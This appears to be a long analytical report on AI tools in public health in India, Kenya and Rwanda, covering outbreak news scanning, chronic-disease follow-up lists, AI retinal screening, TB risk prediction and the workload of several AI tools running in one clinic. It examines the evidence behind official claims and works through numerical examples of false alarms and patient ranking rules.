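Suppose a health centre records nine patients with fever from one village in a week, when it usually sees two. The next day Health Sentinel finds a Marathi news report that 20 people there are ill, and an analyst forwards it. The district officer phones the health centre and learns that the malaria tests were negative and that most of the nine fell ill within four days of each other. The officer can then send someone to take blood for dengue tests and empty water containers where mosquitoes breed, without waiting for five confirmed cases.

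The officer should also ask where the reporter got the story. If it came from the clinic's staff, both signals have the same source, as with the Ahmedabad figures.

Suppose a news report says that three children in a village have died of a "mystery fever", but the clinic recorded no fever that week. The alert may be wrong because the software confused two places with similar names or because the deaths are old. The clinic's records may also be incomplete because the families went to a private doctor, the village health worker has not reached that village yet, or the pharmacist had no time for data entry. The officer should ask the clinic to check its paper register and phone a community health worker who lives in the village. Unless these calls quickly show that the report is wrong, three deaths justify a visit the same day.

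If a clinic's data show no cluster, that should reassure the officer more when the clinic reports fully. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 news alerts concern real outbreaks, close to the share in the NCDC's older evaluation. Suppose also that where clinics report fully, their data show a cluster in 60% of the real outbreaks and, by coincidence, in 10% of the other alerts, while where they report little, the figures are 20% and 5%.

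| Clinic reporting | Real outbreaks among alerts with a matching cluster | Real outbreaks among alerts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 60 of 150 (40%) | 40 of 850 (4.7%) |
| Thin | 20 of 65 (31%) | 80 of 935 (8.6%) |

With full reporting, the absence of a cluster halves the chance of an outbreak, from 10% to about 5%, but with thin reporting it barely changes the chance. An officer who investigated only the alerts that clinic data supported would miss 40 of the 100 outbreaks with full reporting and 80 with thin reporting.

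### Outbreaks that nobody records

An outbreak that neither a clinic nor a newspaper reports may leave no record, whereas a clinic can sometimes discover a missed diagnosis when the patient comes back. The older evaluation found that the media cell detected 14.8% of outbreaks, but that figure can include only outbreaks that somebody eventually recorded. Pant and colleagues tested Health Sentinel on 1,005 articles that the earlier, human-run system had already collected, so their results show how well the software handles those articles but not how many outbreaks never reach the news.

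Comparing the two streams can give a rough estimate of how many outbreaks both miss. Suppose clinics detect 80 outbreaks in a year and news reports cover 30, including 12 that the clinics also detected. The clinics detected 12 of the 30 in the news, or 40%. If they also detected 40% of all outbreaks, there were 200 in total, and 102 appeared in neither stream. This assumes that the streams miss outbreaks independently. A remote village may have neither a reporter nor a clinic with a working internet connection, so the true number missed would probably be higher.

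Official figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. States must report every week even if they have no outbreaks, but IDSP's *Weekly Outbreak Report* (2022) for the week ending 3 April lists reports from only 15 of India's 36 states and territories, four of which reported no outbreaks. The other 21 may have had no outbreaks or may not have reported. Kaviprawin and colleagues found that the eastern region accounted for only 6% of animal-borne disease outbreaks reported between 2018 and 2023. The region reported no outbreaks of leptospirosis, an infection common after floods. The disease could be rare there, or few people may test for it.

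Health Sentinel's developers acknowledge that news coverage is also lower in some regions and languages. They have added local news sites and about 7,000 search terms to compensate, but translation errors in the names of diseases and places still make the system less accurate for articles in Indian languages.

These gaps could also distort predictions. *How Wadhwani AI Uses AI To Predict Disease Outbreaks* (Aryan, 2026) describes a newer project that divides India into 500-by-500-metre squares and estimates which are most vulnerable to particular diseases. Local governments can use the results to direct vaccination and prevention. If the model relies heavily on past reports, places that reported little will look safe and may receive less help. The project also uses social and economic data, which could correct some of this bias.

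### The cost of false alarms

India has nearly 800 districts, so 5,000 alerts in three years come to about two per district per year. If the analysts forwarded all 150 events a day, the average district would receive more than one a week. Their shortlisting saves field staff a lot of work, but some of the events they discard may be the start of a serious outbreak.

A false alarm takes up a lot of staff time when someone has to travel to check it. Sanap and colleagues found village health workers covering 10,000 people or more, compared with an official norm of 3,000 to 5,000. A worker who spends two days on a false alarm is not looking for fever in the other villages, where a real outbreak may be starting.

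Staff also have reasons not to report. One district malaria officer said that state officials scolded the team when more testing turned up more dengue, so the team took a "middle path" in what it reported. A hospital laboratory technician described pressure from a local official to under-report positive results. Officials suspected that some village workers recorded low mosquito counts to avoid the extra work that high counts would bring. If an alert leads to blame or unpaid work, clinics may enter fewer cases, which would make real outbreaks harder to detect.

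### Whether alerts bring an earlier response

The best evidence that news alerts save time predates the AI. Of the outbreaks the media cell detected in the older evaluation, it found more than half before routine surveillance did, but the response to them could still have been slow.

Pant and colleagues report that the number of published events rose by 150% with Health Sentinel compared with the years of manual scanning. In 2024 the software found 96% of the events the cell published. It has clearly taken over most of the searching, and Gulf News' *India turns to AI and real-time analytics to strengthen disease surveillance* reports a 98% cut in workload. But more alerts do not necessarily mean faster help. The health ministry says the alerts have reduced illness and death, but offers no supporting data.

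Kaviprawin and colleagues found that the share of animal-borne disease outbreaks that states reported late fell from 52.6% in 2019 to 5.2% in 2023. They think the likely reason is IHIP, which came into use in 2021 and makes alerts visible immediately. Health Sentinel started in 2022, so its effect cannot be separated from IHIP's in these figures. The data also contain little about the response, because 97.2% of these outbreaks had no follow-up report.

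Officials' example of a rapid response began with a surveillance unit in the city of Nagpur, not with the news scanner. According to Gulf News, the unit noticed children with suspected encephalitis, a swelling of the brain, from the neighbouring district of Chhindwara and alerted the national office, which quickly sent experts. People who recognise an unusual pattern of illness and know whom to call can raise an alarm before any newspaper reports the illness.

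A proper test would introduce the alerts in some districts before others and compare the time from the first patient's illness to the first field visit. IHIP's timestamps would be a poor measure of this. A district officer told Sanap and colleagues that work in the village has usually begun before anyone updates the portal, and other staff raised alerts only after an outbreak was confirmed. Researchers would also need dates from paper registers and phone messages. Hindustan Times' *ICMR launches infectious disease surveillance network for early outbreak warnings* (2026) reports that the Indian Council of Medical Research launched another early-warning network in November 2026, which is meant to use health data in real time or close to it. The launch gives India a new opportunity to collect these dates.

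## AI monitoring of hypertension and diabetes in primary care

The clinic already has a list, called a register, of patients with high blood pressure (hypertension) or diabetes. Software can track these patients' readings, refills and visits, and check photographs of the back of the eye.

A flag from a register usually concerns someone who is at home and feels well, unlike a warning during a consultation. It helps only if a health worker phones or visits the patient, and the patient then comes in.

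### Noisy readings

Blood pressure changes from hour to hour, so one reading is a poor guide to a patient's usual level. Suppose a woman's upper reading averages 134, about two-thirds of her readings fall within 10 points of that, and the software flags anything above 140. A single reading would wrongly flag her 27% of the time, and the average of three visits 15% of the time. For a man whose true average is 150, a single reading would fail to flag him 16% of the time, and a three-visit average 4%. But with monthly visits, the average takes two more months to collect. A sensible rule would wait for more readings when the first is slightly high and act the same day when it is dangerously high.

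The other signals are also ambiguous. The result of a finger-prick sugar test depends on when the patient last ate. The HbA1c blood test reflects average sugar over two or three months, but many small clinics cannot run it. A patient who collected 30 days of tablets 45 days ago may have gone two weeks without any, or may have bought more at a private pharmacy. Someone who misses a visit may have moved, died or gone to another clinic.

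Readings taken at home could fill some of the gaps. PharmAccess, a health nonprofit, describes a project that combined data from a self-monitoring app with clinic records to estimate patients' risk of complications. It found that access to medicines, long-term funding and patients' digital skills remained obstacles.

### Earlier software and newer trials

Indian clinics tried software for managing hypertension and diabetes well before LLMs. *Development of a Smartphone‐Enabled Hypertension and Diabetes Mellitus Management Package* describes the mPower Heart Project, which worked in five community health centres in Himachal Pradesh. A nurse examined each patient and entered the results on a phone, the software drafted a prescription, and a physician checked it. The project enrolled 6,797 people and found hypertension in 6,016, of whom 52% had not known they had it.

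The researchers compared patients' readings before and during the project, with no comparison group. This design tends to make any programme look more effective than it is. People who enter a programme because of one high reading will, on average, have a lower one next time even without treatment.

The mWellcare trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning whole health centres. According to *Protocol for the mWellcare trial*, the trial recruited 3,702 people at 40 centres in rural India. Its tablet and phone app gave treatment prompts based on fixed rules and sent reminders about visits and medicines.

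Researchers have since turned to LLMs. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning* is the registry entry for a trial, in two Indian districts, of an AI tool that nurses use for patients with hypertension, diabetes, breathlessness or fever. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, a review of chatbots for heart disease and diabetes, lists a pilot with 50 hypertension patients in Nigeria, which also had no comparison group. The Nairobi trial by Agweyu and colleagues showed no sign that AI Consult improved the detection of hypertension or testing for diabetes.

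### Kiambu: good advice and double entry

*Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system* (Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool called NCDAI at ten health facilities in Kiambu County, which borders Nairobi. NCDAI uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant passages in a set of reference documents and gives them to an LLM along with the question.

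For the evaluation, the researchers reviewed 1,929 patient records to see who the patients were and what care they received. They collected 300 expert physician reviews of NCDAI's recommendations. They also surveyed 29 clinicians and held 11 interviews.

In the records, 72.8% of patients had a history of hypertension and 43.1% had diabetes. These figures add up to 115.9%, so at least 15.9% of patients had both. A clinic that kept a separate follow-up list for each disease would list these patients twice, and two workers might phone them about two appointments.

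The physicians agreed with the AI's recommendation in 67% of reviews, partly agreed in 26.3% and disagreed in 6.7%. Kamau and colleagues add the first two figures to report 93.3% agreement, which is generous. A doctor who accepts the choice of drug but rejects the dose might count as partly agreeing, and the patient would still get the wrong dose. Most of the disagreements were about medicines and treatment plans, where mistakes can do the most harm.

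Expert approval also does little to predict what clinicians will do with the advice, as the Nairobi trial showed. The Kiambu evaluation reviewed records to establish a baseline and collected opinions through a survey and interviews. It was not designed to measure the effect on patients, so it cannot show whether anyone's blood pressure fell.

The clinicians surveyed were not hostile to the technology. 86% rated their computer skills as moderate or good, and 69% had already heard of AI in healthcare. They most often named patient-related factors (33%) as the barrier to good chronic care, and better advice to clinicians may do little to change these.

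In the interviews, the main obstacle to using NCDAI was double data entry. The clinics still kept paper records, so staff with many patients waiting had to write down each visit and then type it in. If typing took three minutes per patient, a clinician who saw the Kenyan average of 23 outpatients a day and entered them all would spend 69 minutes a day typing.

David Kamau of a Kenyan mission hospital had planned to avoid this by connecting the AI to the county's existing health information systems, according to *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support*, Grand Challenges' description of the grant behind the project. But connecting the systems does not help with information that exists only on paper.

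Double entry is a bigger problem for monitoring than for a single consultation. If a busy nurse skips the typing, the AI cannot advise on that visit, but the patient still gets ordinary care. However, the register then shows that the patient missed an appointment, and every later calculation leaves out the new blood pressure reading.

Kamau and colleagues recommend replacing the paper records. This would remove the duplicate work, but a clinic without back-up power would then need a system that keeps working through a power cut. A long-running programme in western Kenya shows that large electronic registers are possible. It has cared for over 40,000 people with hypertension at 69 facilities, using an electronic record that follows each patient over time, according to *You become free, you can tell her anything*. The programme also works to keep patients in care and maintain a steady supply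 of medicines, which it has tried having peers deliver.

### Eye screening in Kerala

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices. Once this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, threatens sight, about 9% of untreated patients go blind each year, compared with 2% of treated patients, according to the figures used in *Costs and cost-effectiveness of the Kerala pilot screening programme for diabetic retinopathy* (Wittenberg, Anderson and colleagues, 2024). Over five years, leaving deaths aside, that is 38 in 100 untreated patients and 10 in 100 treated patients.

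The south Indian state of Kerala began screening in 2019 with a pilot at 16 family health centres, where staff photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialist graders. In 2025 it launched a successor, Nayanamritham 2.0, in which AI grades the images on the spot. IndiaAI Mission's *Compendium on Real World Impact of AI in Health* has a chapter on the programme. Four of the chapter's five authors work for Remidio, the company that makes the AI, and the fifth works for the state health department.

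An optometrist or another trained worker photographs the retina during a routine visit, using a portable smartphone-based camera. The AI runs on the device without an internet connection. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration (two other common causes of blindness), reports whether the patient probably needs a referral, and highlights the parts of the image that led to this result. The optometrist explains the result and starts the referral. An ophthalmologist at a larger facility then examines the patient and decides on treatment.

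The ophthalmologist therefore guards against false alarms more than missed cases, because the chapter describes specialist review only for patients who are referred. The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy* reports Remidio's results from an independent evaluation on more than 200,000 British screening visits. The AI detected 87% of retinopathy cases that needed referral and about 97% of the most advanced type, so the cases it misses would mostly be milder. Another screening a year later could catch many of them, if the clinic gets those patients to come back. The results may also not apply to images from a portable camera in a Kerala clinic.

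By 2025 Kerala had more than 250 cameras in its public health system and had trained over 100 optometrists. AI screening was running at just over 50 centres, so most of the cameras were probably not yet used for this.

Taking a usable retinal image can be harder than grading it. *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* (Chauhan, Vale et al., 2025) describes a trial with 600 people in rural Punjab. At a local health centre, about a quarter of the first test images were unusable because bright light shrank patients' pupils. After staff blacked out the room, the share fell to 8%. Power cuts and voltage swings damaged equipment, and some patients had to make a second trip.

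The same trial sent optometrists with AI cameras to people's homes. Only 13% of eligible people declined, compared with 40% of those asked to come to the health centre. Distance was the main reason people declined to go to the centre. But home screening took 48 minutes per person, compared with 28 at the centre, and an optometrist could see eight people a day instead of 12.

AI grading saves only a small part of the staff time spent on screening. In Kerala's pilot, each patient took 12 minutes of a nurse's time, one minute of a doctor's and five of a grader's. Their wages came to about 70 rupees, or roughly US$1, per patient. Remidio charges about $3,700 for a device and $1,500 a year for unlimited scans, according to CNA's *India turns to AI to improve healthcare access*. A centre that screened 1,000 people a year would therefore pay $1.50 per person for the software alone, compared with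 the pilot's $1 in wages. A state government may negotiate a lower price, but the better argument for AI grading is that it gives an immediate answer where graders are scarce.

### How many flagged patients reach treatment

According to the Nayanamritham 2.0 programme's chapter, screening has increased and referrals are better targeted, but treatment uptake among flagged patients and the effect on patients' sight still need evaluation.

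The 2019 pilot also lacked full data on how many referred patients went to hospital. Staff screened 5,307 people and referred 1,662, nearly half of them because their images were unusable. Covid arrived within three months of the pilot's end and may have kept some patients away from hospital. Wittenberg and colleagues assumed that 830 had an eye examination, and that 345 received treatment for retinopathy and 160 for cataract.

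Some of these assumptions look high. The researchers took the 345 people treated to be 70% of those diagnosed, which implies that about 490 people, or 9% of those screened, had sight-threatening retinopathy. IndiaAI Mission gives the rate in the pilot as 3.3% after adjustment for age and sex. The adjustment may explain some of the difference, but the gap is large, at almost threefold.

From these assumptions, Wittenberg and colleagues estimated a cost of about 22,000 rupees for each additional year of healthy life, which is very good value. The IndiaAI Mission cites the figure in support of the AI programme, although it comes from a pilot in which people graded the images. The estimate is also a poor measure of how well follow-up works. If attendance and treatment had both been half as high, about 250 fewer people would have been treated, but the cost per healthy year would have risen only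 to about 26,000 rupees because most of the spending was on treatment.

More than half of the estimated benefit came from cataract surgery. A cataract clouds the lens and can make a retinal photograph unusable, so an unusable image can be a reason to refer the patient. A programme that discarded such images would lose much of its benefit.

The evidence is better on whether an immediate result gets more people to hospital. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.9 times as likely to attend a referral appointment after AI screening. The results varied widely, and two of the US studies compared AI with sending every patient with diabetes to an eye clinic, so part of the difference came from referring only selected patients.

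A trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of giving people their results sooner. The AI assessed everyone, and the researchers randomly assigned 275 people who needed referral to hear the result immediately or three to five days later, after human grading. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who heard later.

The effect was larger in Tanzania, in a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that 35.9% of those with retinopathy needing referral saw a specialist within eight weeks after AI screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. Nearly two-thirds of those who needed a specialist in the AI group had therefore still not seen one after eight weeks. According to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy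 screening in Tanzania*, the AI group received their results and counselling on the spot, while the others usually got a phone call two to four weeks later. The faster results and the face-to-face conversation may both have helped.

A clinic can easily lose the advantage of a fast AI result by delivering it late. In Punjab, the AI produced its result during the home visit, but a community health worker gave patients the report up to seven days later.

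Travel is another obstacle. Wittenberg and colleagues estimate that one hospital visit costs a Kerala patient and companion 950 rupees in fares and lost time, more than twice the 400 rupees it cost to screen the patient. The hospital also needs enough appointments. The New Indian Express' *AP launches AI-based pilot to detect diabetic retinopathy in government hospitals* reports that about 3,000 people with diabetes visit one hospital in Andhra Pradesh each month, and that 15–20% show signs of retinopathy. Examining all 450 to 600 of them would take 75 to 100 hours of a doctor's time a month, at the ten minutes per examination that Kerala allowed.

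### The 20 people who do not get a call

Suppose a clinic has 400 people on its hypertension and diabetes register. In one month, 120 of them miss a visit, but the nurse has time to phone only 100. Software ranks the 120 names, and she calls the first 100. Whoever writes the ranking rule therefore decides which 20 people do not get a call.

Say the 120 fall into four groups:

| Group | People | Would return if phoned | Of those returning, need a change of treatment |
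|---|---|---|---|
| Very high last reading, hard to reach | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| High last reading, usually answer | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Near-normal last reading, usually answer | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| No reading for six months | 20 | 8 | 4 |

Three reasonable-sounding rules leave out different people:

| Who comes first | The 20 not called | People who return | Of those, need a change of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
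| People most likely to return | Very high reading, hard to reach | 48 | 16 |
| Highest last reading, with blanks at the bottom | No recent reading | 44 | 15 |
| Highest last reading, with blanks near the top | Half of the near-normal group | 42 | 18 |

The first rule brings back the most patients and would look best in a monthly report, but it skips the people with the most dangerous readings. The third rule brings back the fewest patients but finds the most people who need help. The second and third rules differ only in how they treat a missing reading, which a programmer might decide without asking anyone at the clinic.

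The clinician responsible for chronic care should therefore set the rule with the district's chronic-disease programme. The supplier can show what each rule would have done with last year's patients, but choosing one requires a medical judgement about how much a missed stroke risk matters compared with a missed routine check. The rule should be short enough for the nurse to read, and she should be able to move a patient up the list, because she may know that the patient's husband has just died or that the patient always comes a week late.

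The nurse and the responsible clinician should both see the names of the 20 patients left out of the top 100, with the reason each ranked low. If the screen shows only the top 100, nobody can notice when the same person stays at the bottom for months. Community health workers should get the names from their own villages, since some people who never answer the phone can be reached at home. The workers need to know that the person missed a visit, but they don't need the whole medical record. The district needs only the number of patients left out and which groups they came from.

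A fixed rule can leave out the same people every month. If the clinic chose the 20 at random, someone who kept missing visits would have a one-in-six chance of being skipped in any month and a one-in-216 chance of being skipped three months in a row. Under a fixed ranking, someone with no recent reading who is skipped still has none the next month, so they can be skipped indefinitely. The simplest remedy is to put anyone left out this month at the top of next month's list. The nurse could also reserve five calls for people chosen at random from the bottom of the list. Otherwise the clinic will never find out whether the people it skips are as safe as the ranking suggests.

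The limit of 100 calls is also a decision, made by whoever sets the nurse's hours. In the Punjab trial, research staff took between eight and 17 days to follow up 200 people by phone, trying each person up to three times. At that pace, 100 people would take four to nine working days, a large part of the month for a clinic's only nurse. If 20 people on the list are not called each month, the district can compare the cost of a few more days of staff time with the risk to those patients.

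The list itself may be wrong if staff don't enter every visit. If they left out one in ten of that month's 280 visits, the software would list 148 people as missing, including 28 who had come to the clinic. The nurse would spend some of her 100 calls on patients she had just seen, while 48 people went without a call. She could check the names against the paper register before phoning.

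## Running several AI tools in one clinic: India and Rwanda

An AI tool that is easy to manage on its own may be too much for a small team that already has two others. In India, a nurse working through a follow-up list may work in the same building as a community health officer who has AI tools for two jobs, connecting patients to doctors by video and screening them for tuberculosis (TB). Rwanda is the first country in a programme to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics.

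### Which of India's tools are in use

The table shows the main tools that could reach one of India's smallest public health centres, where community health officers work. Most of the information in it comes from the health ministry's chapter in the compendium published by IndiaAI Mission.

| Tool | What it does | Uses AI? | Status in early 2026 | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSanjeevani decision support | Structures symptoms and suggests diagnoses | Yes | National | Can link to digital health records |
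| Cough Against TB | Screens for lung TB | Yes | Some areas, over 175,000 people screened | Cough recordings and symptoms |
| Prediction of Adverse TB Outcomes | Flags patients likely to stop treatment or die | Yes | National | Ni-kshay |
| TB vulnerability mapping | Ranks places by TB risk | Yes | National | Ni-kshay and other indicators |
| MadhuNetrAI | Grades photographs of the retina | Yes | 41 facilities in 11 states | Retinal photographs |
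| App for community health officers | Advises on care | Not established | Launched in April 2026 | Not established |

Ni-kshay is the Indian government's database of TB patients. The country's news scanner for outbreaks runs inside a separate disease-reporting platform. IANS's *eSanjeevani facilitates over 43 cr telemedicine consultations till November* reports a minister's statement that eSanjeevani is linked to patients' digital health records.

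The Indian Council of Medical Research developed the app for community health officers. Rajput (2026), in *Centre introduces clinical support application for Community Health Officers*, describes it as a decision-support and job-aid tool that matches the 12 packages of services these officers provide. Fixed rules can also provide decision support, as Penda's early reminders did in Nairobi, so it is unclear from this description whether the app uses AI, but using it takes up the officer's time either way.

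Staff at a centre in the northern state of Haryana could encounter three TB tools at once, but state figures in ThePrint's *Haryana uses AI to speed up TB elimination* (2026) suggest that one of them, Cough Against TB, is barely used. The state had introduced 2,654 health workers to the tool, but in about 13 months staff enrolled only 711 people across 609 centres, or just over one per centre. It flagged 140 of them for further tests. The tool that predicts bad outcomes, by contrast, had identified 18,591 high-risk patients in the state since April 2023. The number of tools deployed is therefore a poor guide to how many flags a clinic receives.

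### How many consultations used AI

eSanjeevani is India's national telemedicine service. In its main form, a community health officer sits with the patient and connects them to a doctor at a larger facility, according to proceedings of the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The officer records the patient's complaints in a structured form, and the software suggests possible diagnoses to the doctor.

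*AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani* describes how a government AI centre built the software. The developers drew on 64 million earlier consultations and extracted about 220,000 usable records. They started with 115 symptoms and had expanded the list to 300 by 2025. The symptom form also takes account of the patient's age and gender. Expert clinicians checked the questions and the suggested diagnoses before the launch. The developers report better diagnostic precision, but the study's three phases covered only building, checking and introducing the software, and it did not compare patients treated with and without it. Wadhwani AI, which helped develop the software, lists 31 diagnoses that it covers, so a patient with any other illness can get only a wrong suggestion or none.

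Sources disagree about how many consultations used these suggestions. IMPRI's *eSanjeevani* and the main text of the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both report that the AI system supported over 282 million consultations, but a table in the Bureau's document puts the number aided by AI-recommended diagnoses at 12 million.

In *AI Based Diagnostic Tools in Healthcare* (2025), the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament that the 282 million consultations were those that benefited from "standardized data capture", which means the structured form. In March 2025 it had reported 196 million consultations with standardised data and 12 million aided by AI-recommended diagnoses over the same period. The AI's suggestions therefore played a part in about 6% of consultations.

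The Press Information Bureau seems to have paired the old figure of 12 million aided consultations with the newer total, which makes the share look closer to 4%. If the share had stayed at 6%, there would have been about 17 million aided consultations by November 2025. The ministry does not define "aided", so its figure might include every consultation in which a doctor saw a suggestion, or only those in which the doctor accepted one.

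### The claimed 27% fall in bad TB outcomes

Prediction of Adverse TB Outcomes uses data recorded at the start of treatment to identify patients who may die or stop taking their medicines. It has analysed over 2.2 million patient records and flagged about 750,000 people, or 34%. Wadhwani AI's *How AI is helping health workers bridge the follow-up gap* gives national rates of 2.6% for loss to follow-up and 4.2% for death. At those rates, about 150,000 of the 2.2 million would die or be lost to follow-up. Even if the tool flagged all of them, four in five flagged patients would have neither outcome. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to an extra phone call, but few TB teams can give intensive support to a third of their patients.

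The ministry reported a 27% decline in adverse outcomes after deployment, but gave no baseline, period or comparison group. The figure probably comes from a partial rollout, although the Press Information Bureau says the decline followed nationwide deployment. The ministry had already published the figure in March 2025, and a Wadhwani AI page with data from July 2025 still described a rollout in 15 states and territories.

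According to BioSpectrum India's *Wadhwani Institute deploys AI solution for TB treatment at govt health facilities* (2023), TB staff in Haryana were also to give flagged patients intensive care for six to 12 months. High-risk patients receive a monthly food parcel as well. If outcomes improved, the extra care and food may be the reason, and a simple rule might have identified the same patients.

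Wadhwani AI gives a different figure, a 20% reduction among patients who received follow-up. Such a comparison can show a benefit where none exists. Suppose that 1,000 patients are flagged and 150 of them will die or drop out whatever staff do, 50 of them before anyone can visit. If staff then visit a random selection of the other 950, about 10.5% of those visited (100 out of 950) will die or drop out, compared with 15% of everyone flagged. That looks like a 30% reduction, although the visits had no effect. Wadhwani AI also reports about 35,000 high-risk patients and 22,000 interventions, which suggests that many flagged patients got no help.

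A fair test would provide the same food and visits in every district. Half the districts, chosen at random, would use the AI to select patients, and the rest would use a simple rule based on age, other illnesses and earlier TB treatment. India Med Today's *Wadhwani AI deploys TB treatment solutions in Haryana hospitals* quotes Haryana's TB officer calling the 2023 deployment a "study", but neither the ministry nor the developer describes such a design.

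### Rwanda's plans and progress

In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced *Horizon 1000* (OpenAI, 2026), which commits $50 million in funding and technology to 1,000 African clinics and their communities. They aim to reach all the clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That averages $50,000 per clinic. At the Nairobi trial's fee of four cents per patient, a clinic with 60 patients a day would spend less than $900 a year on the model, so most of the cost is likely to be equipment, connections, training and support. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, warns that earlier technology projects struggled once the initial money ran out.

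Rwanda planned to start by testing in more than 50 clinics, according to the Associated Press' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). In July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described reaching 1,000 clinics as a plan and Rwanda as the pilot.

Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre, which opened in April 2025, combines data from community health workers, health centres and hospitals. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026) reports that the health ministry credits the centre with shorter waiting times and better disease surveillance, but gives no measurements. A planned expansion includes early warnings of outbreaks. In September 2026 the centre's director, Eric Remera, said in KT Press's *Five Years On, Rwanda Is Leading the Edge of Digital Health* (2026) that information had mostly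 travelled upwards and that the next task was to send it back to the people providing care. That would help clinics but also give them more flags.

The first tool most Rwandan nurses are likely to use is an electronic record called eBuzima. Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools* reports that it is used in around 70% of the country's roughly 500 health centres. The nonprofit helped redesign it after asking nurses what they wanted. It now has a worklist of high-risk patients, a feature that does not need AI. One nurse noticed on the list a pregnant woman who had previously had a caesarean and was overdue for referral to hospital. The government plans to connect eBuzima to the tools used by about 60,000 community health workers, so that alerts can pass between the systems.

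PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* reports that those workers already have a phone app that guides them through fixed diagnostic steps, and that the government is studying whether an LLM could help too. In a separate evaluation, CHW Central (2026) reports that referrals fell by about 24% after health workers received a phone-based screening tool. Fewer referrals mean fewer trips for patients, but the figure alone does not show whether any patient who needed hospital care missed it.

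*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five LLMs with those from local doctors and nurses, using questions collected from 101 Rwandan community health workers. Experts scored every model above the clinicians, and the best, Gemini-2, beat the doctors by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. For questions in Kinyarwanda, one model produced unusable answers, while the other four lost about 0.15 points but still outscored the clinicians. This is encouraging because the head of a Rwandan AI company warned in Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026) that tools without Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to care.

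The test was easier than a real consultation. Nurses had removed 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, including those with too little information for a sound answer, which a deployed tool would have to handle. The experts also seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic study, in which an LLM analyses recordings of 800 actual consultations and an expert panel judges whether its referral decisions are better than the health worker's. Recruitment began in July 2025.

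Checking the answers could cost far more than producing them. An LLM answer cost less than half a US cent. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if every community health worker asked one question per working day, human review would cost over $13 million a year, even if reviewers were paid a tenth of what the study paid its own. Reviewing a random 1% would cost about $140,000 and cover about 150,000 answers. That is enough to measure how often the model is wrong, but it would not stop a particular bad answer from reaching a patient.

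### Nine false flags a day

Suppose a clinic sees 60 patients a day and runs three tools on each of them (a note checker, a TB screen and a chronic-disease prompt), and each tool wrongly flags 5% of patients. Together, the tools raise nine false flags a day. If the tools' errors are independent, 85.7% of patients (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) get no false flag, and the nine flags fall on eight or nine patients. Checking each flag for three minutes would take 27 minutes a day, enough time for five of the five-minute consultations that researchers timed in Mozambique.

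Each supplier could accurately advertise a 5% false-alarm rate, while the clinic would wrongly flag 14% of its patients. If each problem affected 1% of patients and each tool caught 90% of cases, the clinic would also get one or two correct flags a day. A manager deciding whether to add a tool should therefore consider the total number of flags per day and who has to read them.

The 27 minutes exclude calls from a follow-up list, questions from the district about a possible outbreak, and time spent on correct flags. In Haryana the cough tool currently adds very little work, so the example shows what could happen if a clinic used all its tools as intended.

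### When the tools share an error

Tools that use the same record can all go wrong because of one entry. If a health worker types a child's weight as 6 kg instead of 16, a dose checker may flag an overdose, a growth tool may flag malnutrition and a note checker may flag a child in danger. A nurse could easily take these for three separate reasons to worry. This is how the same nine false flags a day would look if the tools' errors coincided completely:

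| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients wrongly flagged | 8.6 | 3 |
| Time if staff check each flag separately | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Time if staff check each patient once | 26 minutes | 9 minutes |

Shared errors can thus save time, provided the software groups flags by patient and shows which entry caused them.

Missed cases are more worrying. Extra tools protect less against them when the tools share the same errors, as also happens when AI models check each other's advice. If 50 very sick patients have no temperature recorded and every tool needs it, all three tools could miss those 50, and a fourth that uses the same record would not help.

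India's TB tools could all miss the same people. Vulnerability mapping, like India's outbreak predictions, relies partly on past reports. A village where few people get tested may therefore look low-risk, so health workers may screen less there and fewer people may get the cough test. The tool that predicts bad outcomes cannot find people who were missed, because it covers only patients who have started treatment. Testing people in a few randomly chosen "low-risk" villages each year would show whether the map's 20 or more other indicators make up for the lack of testing.

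### When the tools disagree

If a man has been coughing for three weeks, the cough app might flag possible TB, the telemedicine software suggest bronchitis, and the map put his village in the low-risk zone. These outputs are more compatible than they seem, because the map shows the risk for his village rather than for him, and bronchitis may be the most likely cause of a cough even when TB is possible.

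A majority vote would be a bad way to decide. Suppose the cough app's flag means the man has a 10% chance of TB, and the telemedicine software fails to suggest TB in 70% of people who have it and 95% of those who don't. When the software doesn't suggest TB for him, his chance falls only to 7.6%. He still needs a sputum test, because the test is cheap and missing TB could do him serious harm. A sensible rule is to act on the more dangerous possibility when the test is cheap and safe. When the next step is risky or expensive, such as a strong medicine or a long journey, the clinician should call a doctor.

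Before calling, the clinician should check whether both tools have the same facts. One may have this morning's blood pressure and the other a reading from last month.

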